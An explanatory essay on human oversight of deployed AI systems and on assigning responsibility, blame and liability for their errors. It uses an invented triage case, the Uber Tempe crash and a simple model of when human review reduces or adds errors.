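# Human oversight of deployed AI systems, responsibility for their errors, and the side effects of assigning blame

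## What do oversight, responsibility and liability mean for an AI system that errs?

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches, checks, approves or can override what an AI system does. Organisations use it because AI systems make mistakes, and because people harmed by a mistake want somebody to answer for it. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, and most other large governance frameworks rely on it too. People now also apply two older ideas, responsibility from moral philosophy and liability from law, to cases where an AI system made a mistake, a person had approved the result, and a company had built or bought the system. Whether blaming any of them makes the next mistake less likely is a separate question.

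### The triage case

A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. A nurse measures her pulse, blood pressure and temperature and types in her symptoms. Within seconds, a triage program displays a recommended level of 4 on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with normal vital signs and no chest pain listed as the reasons. The nurse has eleven more people waiting and confirms the level. The woman is having a heart attack, and a doctor first sees her three hours later.

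The case is invented, but the program resembles real ones. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an economic evaluation of a tool at several sites in the United States, describes software that estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and converts these risks into a recommended triage level. Nurses there may follow the recommendation or choose another level.

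Four parties are involved. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, built the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital, which chose the product and decided how many nurses would work the shift. The nurse is the overseer, assigned to check the output. The patient is the affected person and had no say in any of this. After the sale, the hospital sets up, uses and inspects the system, but the developer remains responsible for its design and updates, as Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*.

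### Cause, blame, explanation and compensation

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. *Hart on Responsibility* lists the senses Hart distinguished: holding a role, causing an outcome, being liable for it, and having the mental capacity to be held to account. When an AI system errs, it helps to separate causing the harm, being morally to blame for it, owing an explanation and owing compensation.

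The causes of an error are the easiest thing to establish, but they help the least in deciding who is responsible or liable. The model's output, the hospital's purchase of the system and the nurse's click all contributed to the three-hour wait.

Being to blame for a harm takes more than causing it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) sets out a common analysis, on which a person is to blame for a harm only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Somebody who knocks over a vase because a running child barged into them is not to blame, because they lacked control. Somebody who breaks a vase by opening a door is not to blame either if they had no reason to suspect it was there. The nurse had some control, because they could have changed the level, but it is much less clear whether they should have recognised a heart attack without chest pain.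 The developer and the hospital may have equally good excuses. When no person seems to meet the conditions for blame, philosophers call the harm a responsibility gap.

People can owe an explanation before anyone has settled who is to blame. In Duff's example, the owner of a parked car may fairly expect the driver who hit it to explain what happened. The explanation may clear the driver, for instance if he swerved to miss a small boy. Swerving to miss a snail would not clear him, and neither would a steering failure if he had neglected to have the car checked. Duff argues that in ordinary morality people owe such an explanation even for pure accidents. The patient can therefore ask the nurse, the hospital and the developer to explain themselves without accusing any of them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to people who set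 the limits within which an AI system acts by itself. They argue that these people must answer for what follows regardless of fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

Tort law is the branch of private law through which an injured person claims damages from whoever wronged them. Someone can owe damages without being to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case of a farmer who tried to reduce the risk of his haystack catching fire but made it worse, and the fire burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that the farmer had done as well as he was able to, but still made him pay. An employer can also owe damages for an employee's carelessness.

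If few competent nurses would have caught this heart attack, the nurse who missed it is part of the cause and owes the patient an explanation, but is not to blame. The nurse does not have to pay anything, though the hospital or the developer may.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) put these distinctions to mock jurors. They judged whether the victim, the deployer and the user of an AI system each contributed to the harm, did so intentionally, should have prevented it because of a role, promise or warning, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. The triage nurse should prevent such errors because that is the nurse's job, but has little time to do it with eleven patients waiting. When the gap between what a person should prevent and what they could prevent is wide, the oversight is nominal, meaning that the person is formally in charge but lacks the time, information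 or power to change the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame in such a position a "moral crumple zone".

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide responsibility by stage instead. The model's owner and the deployer are responsible for the accuracy of a prediction. Whoever adopts a recommendation is responsible for the quality of that decision, together with whoever gave them the authority to make it. If the adopter exercised no judgement, they argue, responsibility for the decision passes to whoever is responsible for the recommendation. They present this as their own synthesis. A patient's lawyer could object that confirming by reflex was the nurse's error. That objection is convincing unless the hospital had arranged the shift so that nobody had time to think.

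### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Courts compare that care with what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, so the farmer's best efforts were not a defence.

Strict liability makes a party liable for harm whether or not it was careless. It typically covers unusual dangers such as blasting with dynamite, while everyday activities usually fall under negligence.

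The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when everyone was careful. Suppose the developer tested the triage model thoroughly, the hospital trained its staff and the nurse looked at the patient properly. Under a negligence rule, the patient bears the loss. Under strict liability, the party responsible for the source of danger pays regardless (Wagner, 2012, *Strict Liability*). Wagner warns against exaggerating the contrast, because reasonable care demands more precautions as the danger grows, which brings negligence closer to strict liability for the most dangerous activities. The two rules still differ, and how much depends on how many errors remain after everyone has taken due care.

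### Why some errors will remain

An AI triage program has to turn a probability into a level of urgency, so somebody must choose a threshold. Unless the model separates sick people from healthy ones perfectly, a threshold that leaves fewer sick people at the back of the queue also sends more healthy people to the front. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found studies in which the tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, and between 8% and 29% as more urgent. The studies defined these errors differently, so the ranges are of little use for comparing tools. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage.

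A triage level is a single answer that a doctor can later mark right or wrong. Language models produce long texts and computer code, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that there is often no single correct answer to check these against. The models also have abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated, which can fail in unfamiliar ways. AI agents are also hard to test because their makers design them to carry out many steps by themselves, without step-by-step instructions. No tester can list every sequence of actions in advance, and testing even a fair share of them costs more than most deployers can pay.

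A model's accuracy can also decline after release, even if nobody changes the model, because patients, equipment and record-keeping habits change. Meanwhile, developers keep improving their products. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes today's general-purpose models as unreliable in many respects but becoming more reliable extremely fast. These improvements reduce the number of errors per task, while people hand over more tasks.

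### In, on and over the loop

If testing cannot remove every error before release, someone has to deal with the rest during use. Writers often describe that person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the terms loosely. Baum and Laux distinguish them more clearly by what the process needs to produce a result. With a human in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the system produces its output by default, and the person can stop or change it. An older scale of automation levels treats this difference as just one more step. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto it.

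A human over the loop sets goals and limits in advance and reviews the results in bulk. Baum and Laux count setting limits as a way of being on the loop, along with live monitoring and periodic review. Tutors did periodic review in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), reading records of students' chats with an AI system and giving feedback on its answers. Setting goals and limits in advance may be the only practical choice for fast agents. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a professor's correspondence an hour. The professor would lose the benefit of having the agent if they had to approve each item.

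The table applies the arrangements to the triage case; the failures in the last column follow Darapaneni and colleagues.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | In the hospital | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No level takes effect | The nurse confirms every level | Rubber-stamping when the queue is long |
| On the loop | The program's level stands | A senior nurse watches the board and corrects it | Fading attention, too many alerts |
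| Over the loop | The program runs on under the existing limits | A safety lead bars low levels for certain symptoms and reviews monthly figures | Harm to a single patient comes to light late |

Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to three fields: aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. This role draws on the engineering theory of supervisory control, associated with Thomas Sheridan, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. In the debate on weapons, the person authorises a grave act, and whether someone is in or on the loop bears on whether the use of force is lawful. In machine learning, the person supplies feedback, for instance by labelling the examples a model is least certain about, and the developer trains the model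 on that feedback.

The triage nurse may have all three jobs at once. The hospital expects the nurse to catch the system's mistakes and authorise the triage level, and the developer may collect the nurse's decisions as training data. If so, the next version would be trained to treat any mistake the nurse approved as a correct answer.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the "loop" metaphor. Sheridan's diagrams showed a real circuit that a person could join, with information running from sensors to a controller and instructions running back to the machinery. A program that scores patients has no such return path. The phrase also evokes its everyday sense, in which someone "kept in the loop" receives information and need not act. Wilson and colleagues compare careless use of the phrase to greenwashing and advise readers to ask what effect the person has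 on the decision and what evidence supports the claim. That advice is sound, but the case for abandoning the terms is weaker, since Baum and Laux show that they can be defined exactly. Still, specifying exactly where a person sits in the process does little to guarantee meaningful oversight, because a compulsory sign-off is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense even when the person signs without looking.

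### What effective oversight requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper grew out of a 2025 meeting at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, where researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law worked towards a common definition.

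The definition requires oversight to be "deliberate", so an organisation must assign the role and train people for it; a colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count. The definition also allows for several overseers at different distances from the AI system. In the paper's own example of hospital brain scans, radiologists review what the AI system flags, a senior radiologist audits their decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for declining accuracy. A triage department could be organised in the same way, so that the nurse is no longer the only safeguard.

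On this account, catching errors requires that the errors be detectable, that the overseer be able to identify them, and that the available interventions work. The chance that oversight stops an error is the chance that the error leaves a noticeable trace, times the chance that the overseer then notices it, times the chance that the overseer's action then changes the outcome. With invented figures of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is about 0.5, so about half of the errors get through even though each condition usually holds. If only three errors in ten leave a trace, a nurse who notices every trace and has an override that always works still stops no more than 30% of them. Threatening the nurse with discipline can at best raise the second probability. The first depends largely on what the developer puts on the screen, and the third on whether the hospital has a bed and a doctor free when the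 nurse raises the alarm.

### Where blame and penalties take hold

An accountability design is any rule or mechanism that attaches blame, penalties or rewards to an outcome. These designs can affect companies, overseers and models. Damages, fines and lost customers can lead companies to change what they build, how they test it and whether they sell it. Discipline, reputation and conscience affect how closely overseers watch the machine and how readily they overrule it. Models change through training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces outputs and training adjusts it towards those that score higher, so the scoring rule serves the same purpose as a penalty.

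No court can directly apply that last kind of penalty. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) states that AI systems remain objects in tort law, incapable of legal responsibility. If the patient sues and wins, the triage model stays the same until its developer retrains it, moves the threshold or withdraws it. A developer who wants to avoid another such lawsuit might lower the threshold for urgent care, and the next patient with a heart attack would then wait behind more people whom the program had marked as urgent.

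## Can anyone be blamed for an error that nobody foresaw?

No court can punish the triage model, so any blame for the missed heart attack has to fall on people. The nurse, the hospital and the developer may each have a good excuse, however. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines make some such excuses unavoidable. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of those facts.
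2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither its maker nor its user can predict and control everything it does.
3. Some of the things that such machines do cause harm.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some harms.

Matthias argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by listing what the machine will do in normal use. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that changes its own rules after delivery no longer behaves as its manual describes.

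Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the shortest possible, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a given morning. The system learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot remove every error without stopping it from learning.

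Society can therefore either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Matthias thought the first option unrealistic, because simple programs that people can check in advance cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. He also did not think that an expert could stand beside every machine. Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and nobody would need it if a pathologist were available.

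### Do makers and users lack knowledge and control?

Unlike Matthias's lift, the triage program stays the same until its developer retrains it, so the developer can test the same model that the hospital will use. The model can still behave unexpectedly, because nobody can tell what a neural network has learned just by reading the numbers inside it. But the nurse has more control than the second premise allows. Matthias considers supervision impossible when the machine has better information than its operator or works too fast. The triage nurse can see the patient, which the program cannot, and has to confirm every level. The nurse does lack time, which the hospital could have provided.

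Whether anyone knew enough to be blamed depends on what they needed to know. Nobody knew that this particular woman would get the wrong level, but the developer and the hospital could know that some patients would. If the program rates 2% of cases as less urgent than they are, the lowest figure in the systematic review of triage tools, a department that sees 10,000 patients a year should expect about 200 such errors. Matthias anticipated this reply and wrote that a statistic about how most lifts perform guarantees nothing about a particular lift, and so does not help to decide who is responsible. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because people blame a driver who speeds past a school even though the driver could not have known which child would run into the road. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly warning of its dangers.

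In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use this kind of reasoning to trace blame to an earlier decision. In their view, a manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, can deserve blame for that choice. They consider it more controversial to blame the engineers, who have less say in such choices.

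An earlier decision can be blamed for an error only if the decision was wrong. If the hospital tested the tool well, trained its staff and made the department safer by using it, some of the 200 errors would be nobody's fault. Such harms occurred before there were learning machines. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole, which is also nobody's fault.

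Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept blameless accidents with AI if the risk were as low as technology allows and the system kept the danger to each individual small. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this would encourage people to let engineers decide how much risk is acceptable. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' views of what is reasonable. Their objection also applies to triage, because how many missed heart attacks a hospital should tolerate depends partly on how long other patients may have to wait, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

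*Find the Gap* (2024) disputes the first premise instead. People constantly act with incomplete knowledge and control, and others still hold them responsible. If these limits were enough to remove responsibility, holding people responsible for anything would make no sense. On this account, holding people responsible is a social practice, justified because it helps them become more responsible. The case for blaming a developer then depends partly on whether blame improves developers' conduct, which philosophy alone cannot settle.

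### Is there a gap, and is it always bad?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as follows. A human can answer for the harm if people can trace it to them, and otherwise there is no fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. Tigard concedes much of what Matthias claimed with the second point, since Matthias also thought it unjust to blame anyone in such cases.

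Tigard also argues, more constructively, that responsibility is a flexible process. After a harm, people can take measures against designers, programmers or users, or change how they deal with the technology in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) questions whether this is enough. Because neural networks are opaque, it is hard to match measures against designers to the harm the network caused. Fixing a faulty network afterwards also does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

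Kiener (2024) argues that responsibility is abundant, with many people responsible for the same harm. This describes the triage case well, but it leaves open how much blame each person deserves.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the gap into four:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
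- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why a diagnostic program reached its result.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. Some US states used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not give reasons for its mistakes.
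- **Active responsibility:** the people who design, buy or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

A hospital can close some of these gaps without closing others. For example, it may be able to prevent the next missed heart attack even if nobody deserves blame for this one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about culpability gaps partly because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful. They also point out that large organisations had such gaps long before machine learning, because they divide decisions among so many people that no individual controls the result.

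Danaher would welcome some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where two duties conflict and neither outweighs the other, so any decision does some wrong. In one of his examples, a doctor can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. Whoever decides may feel guilty, and others may blame them unfairly. A machine could decide without distress, but people would benefit fully only if nobody then looked for a human to blame.

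One objection is that hospital managers who delegate a tragic choice remain responsible for the outcome. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the choice is tragic, as when people in a dispute turn to an arbitrator.

Danaher's argument does not cover the missed heart attack, because it was a factual error that no duty to another patient required. Setting the program's threshold comes closer to a tragic choice, since any threshold makes some patients wait for the sake of others. Managers could abuse the argument by calling an ordinary cost-saving decision tragic. Danaher recognises this danger and wants open discussion before anyone hands such a choice to a machine.

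### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent responsibility gaps through design. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many people endorsed the principle without a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that nominal oversight, such as pressing a button by reflex whenever a light goes on, is not meaningful control, and they propose two necessary conditions for it.

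The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that the "system" includes the people and the organisation around the machine, so the nurse can supply a response that the program lacks. Tracking failed in the triage case because the program gave too little weight to the possibility of a heart attack without chest pain, and the nurse had no time to think of it. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians, adds that somebody has to establish whose moral reasons count. A manager who wants a shorter queue and a patient who fears being overlooked may want different thresholds.

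The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one human in the chain of design and use. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's version, that person must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, understand that others may rightly hold them to account for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role.

The nurse knows that people will ask questions if a patient is harmed, but may never have learned that the program does badly on heart attacks without chest pain. The developer's engineers may know about this weakness, but not that a single nurse will have eleven more patients waiting. The hospital's manager knows about the staffing, but perhaps not about the weakness. None of them alone knows enough to prevent the error, although together they do. The tracing condition therefore fails, even though a person confirmed the level. The condition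 could hold if the developer told the hospital's safety lead about the weakness, and the safety lead accepted responsibility for it and had the authority to bar low levels for certain symptoms and call in more staff.

Even then, a patient might still die when the safety lead has done everything right. A hospital could also fake compliance by appointing somebody, sending them the manual and giving them no real authority, so that it had someone to blame when something went wrong.

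### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about people in that position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. Elish argues that this can happen accidentally or intentionally, and that press coverage contributes to it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off cooling-water pumps because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Newspapers nevertheless reported that human error was the main cause. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the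 accident worse, but they had little chance of understanding what was happening.

### The Tempe crash

Elish opens with the more recent death of Elaine Herzberg, 49. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the report on the crash by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

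The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the software kept changing its classification and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At the road's speed limit of 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds and 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. KPBS (2019) reported that Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking, which Streetsblog USA says was incompatible with the self-driving system.

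The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for an extended period towards where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device. In an early interview with the NTSB, however, she said she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display and had used neither of her phones until she called the emergency services.

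Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune reported that Uber's test unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' task was. It also told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

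A county attorney decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Matthias's argument does not excuse Uber. The company's software was not designed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although pedestrians had used that stretch of road before. Even if nobody at Uber foresaw this exact failure, the common analysis of blame requires only that somebody should have known, and anyone who tests cars on public streets should expect people to cross the road.

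The operator might have prevented the death by watching the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat either. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find it too simple to treat her as the only person in control. Uber chose to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the Arizona authorities allowed this because they wanted to attract technology companies. On their view, Uber and the authorities both appear to deserve some of the blame, and both owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

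### How one accident can produce too little blame and too much

When several people share control of a system, one of them can get too much blame while the others get too little. Suppose a manager removes the second operator, an engineer fails to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and the remaining operator looks away. Each deserves part of the blame. But the operator can end up with all of it, because her lapse is on video and the others made their decisions months earlier, in meetings and code.

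A true gap can also lead people to scapegoat someone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, drawing on earlier work by Danaher, note that people who find no legitimate target for their anger may want to punish somebody anyway. After a blameless triage error, the nurse whose confirmation is in the records would be an obvious target. Whether the nurse would also feel responsible is a separate question, which researchers have studied in an experiment with drones.

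### Who deserves blame and who should pay

An injured person may need money whether or not anybody deserves blame. Danaher treats the lack of someone to blame and the lack of someone to pay as separate gaps, and suggests social insurance funds for the second. Strict liability can also close that gap. People can also voluntarily accept some responsibility even when they are not strictly to blame, as Nyholm, Lang and colleagues recommend for harms from opaque medical AI.

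Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on payment alone. A rich company may find it cheaper to pay damages than to change its conduct, and liability does not cover risky behaviour until it has caused provable harm. A fund could compensate the triage patient without anyone finding out why the program rated her a 4, and the program would then give the next patient like her the same rating.

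## Why keep a human in the loop instead of automating fully?

If the nurse confirms nearly every level the triage program recommends, the hospital could apply the program's levels automatically and use the nurse's time for patients. The right choice depends on what the nurse is there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of more than forty government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, and complain that policymakers rarely say what the person should accomplish. Of the nine possible roles they list, five matter most here: correcting errors, coping with the unexpected, giving reasons, respecting the person affected, and being someone to hold accountable.

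### What the person is there to do

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud without anyone checking. The program sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people never opened. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

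A person can also correct errors by noticing circumstances that the program doesn't account for. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a program estimates the risk of a treatment assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses one. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate. Policymakers may also want a person to correct bias, such as facial recognition's higher error rate for Black women than for white men. An audit seems better suited for this than a reviewer who sees one face at a time, because such a bias shows up only across many cases.

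A human overseer can take over when the system breaks down unexpectedly. The overseer doesn't have to approve each decision to do this, but does have to understand the system. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. Boeing had also misled the regulator about that system, so the pilots' training materials did not describe it adequately. Crootof and colleagues use the case to illustrate the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers assume that adding a person will simply make up for the machine's weaknesses. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

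A person can also give reasons for a decision, which many AI systems cannot do well. That helps only if the person knows how the system reached its result. A nurse who doesn't know why the program chose level 4 can only invent a justification afterwards. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human presence may make a decision look more legitimate even when the reasons are poor. The hospital could instead have someone prepare an explanation when a patient asks for one, provided it keeps the necessary records.

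The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, letting a machine make a serious decision about someone treats that person as an object, so a human must take part every time. In the weak form, people must be able to explain their circumstances and contest the result, and a good appeal process could make that possible. A nurse who confirms the machine's decision by reflex satisfies neither form. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that debates about oversight usually focus on the professional who uses the system. The person affected also needs room to understand and question the decision.

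Having someone to hold accountable is the weakest of the five reasons for reviewing every decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that an overseer may be responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the overseer becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors they had little control over. The law could hold the developer or the hospital answerable even if no one reviewed the decisions, and *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability in that direction.

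The other four roles are to slow the system down, preserve jobs, connect the system to its users, and show that somebody has done something about the risks. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop are there mainly for the last of these.

### Appeals and audits

Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, propose bringing in human experts only on appeal, much as higher courts hear only some cases. The experts can then concentrate on decisions that somebody disputes. This works for a refused loan if the applicant learns of the refusal and has time to appeal. It would not have helped the woman in the emergency department, who had no way of knowing that her level was wrong and could not wait for an appeal. The people whom MIDAS accused through messages in a mailbox they didn't read had no real chance to object either. People who benefit from a mistake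 have no reason to appeal.

Audits can find errors that nobody complains about, but usually after the harm is done. That delay is acceptable if someone can easily reverse the decision. But AI agents can delete files or transfer money, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise them while they run because some of their mistakes are irreversible.

### When does review reduce errors?

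Even where a person can review every decision in time, the review may add more errors than it removes. Let *e* be the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns. The errors left after review are those the overseer missed, *e*(1 − *c*), plus those the overseer introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*:

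final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the overseer catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct outputs. For 10,000 decisions, the results are as follows.

| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 (6.8%) |
| 4% | 400 | 200 | 192 | 392 (3.9%) |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 (2.5%) |
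| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 200 | 205 (2.0%) |

Review helps only if the overseer corrects more errors than they introduce, so *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

With these figures, review helps only if the AI system is wrong more than 3.8% of the time. An overseer who improved the results of an early version can therefore worsen the results of a later, better one, even if they are just as competent as before.

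The formula assumes that an overseer who spots an error always replaces it with the right answer. This is true when there are only two possible answers, but triage has five levels, and a nurse might move a patient from level 4 to level 3 when the right level was 2.

It also treats *c* and *f* as fixed. In practice, an overseer who rarely sees an error may pay less attention. If *c* falls to 20% while *f* stays at 2%, the break-even error rate rises to about 9%. But an overseer who trusts the system may also overturn fewer correct outputs. If *f* falls to 0.2% as well, the break-even rate is only about 1%. Finding out which case is more realistic requires measuring how overseers perform at work.

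Finally, the formula counts all errors equally. A nurse who wrongly moves a healthy patient up the queue does less harm than one who leaves a heart attack at level 4. For the system that errs 1% of the time, review corrects 50 errors and introduces 198, so it is still worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than about four times the harm of each new one. That may well be true of heart attacks, provided the nurse's own mistakes mostly move patients up.

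An overseer can review only the outputs that the system marks as uncertain. Suppose the same system marks 500 of its 10,000 outputs this way, and those 500 include 60 of its 100 errors. An overseer who reviews only those corrects 30 errors and introduces about 9, which leaves 79 errors, compared with 100 after no review and 248 after universal review. This depends on the system marking the outputs that are likely to be wrong. A program that assigns level 4 with high confidence because a patient has normal vital signs and no chest pain would never send her case to the nurse.

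### The case for full automation

The calculation is a serious argument for removing the reviewer. If a hospital with the 1% system and the overseers described above required review, 148 more patients per 10,000 would get a wrong level. At 30 seconds per confirmation, the nurses would also spend 83 hours reviewing those 10,000 patients. Anyone who defends the review has to name another benefit that outweighs the added errors and time, and accountability is a poor candidate if the nurse had no time to think.

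The case for full automation also has some experimental support. Wilson and colleagues, who do not advocate full automation, cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI outperformed the humans and increased it where the AI did not. Because the comparison is with the better of the two, the average result does not mean that people do worse with AI than without it.

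The argument for automation depends on knowing the system's error rate, *e*, where it will be used. The system might err in 1% of cases overall but in 20% of cases among patients who have heart attacks without chest pain. For that group, the same nurse would prevent far more errors than they caused. The error rate can also rise after the hospital removes the nurse, and nobody may notice unless the hospital has kept some other check. The case for full automation is therefore strongest where a deployer makes many similar decisions, soon learns which were wrong and can undo them. Emergency triage meets the first condition better than the other two.

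### Article 22 and the nominal human

The law can be a reason to keep a human involved, even if doing so does not improve accuracy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions, such as loan refusals, that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

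Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a lender employs a clerk to click "confirm" on each refusal its program recommends. At 20 seconds per application, the clerk can process 1,440 in an eight-hour day. If the click counts as human involvement, the lender avoids Article 22 by paying one salary, and the refusals are the same as before. This nominal oversight costs the lender less than employing someone competent to disagree with the program. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, would have added to the incentive because, as Wilson and colleagues note, it left out systems in which a human played a role.

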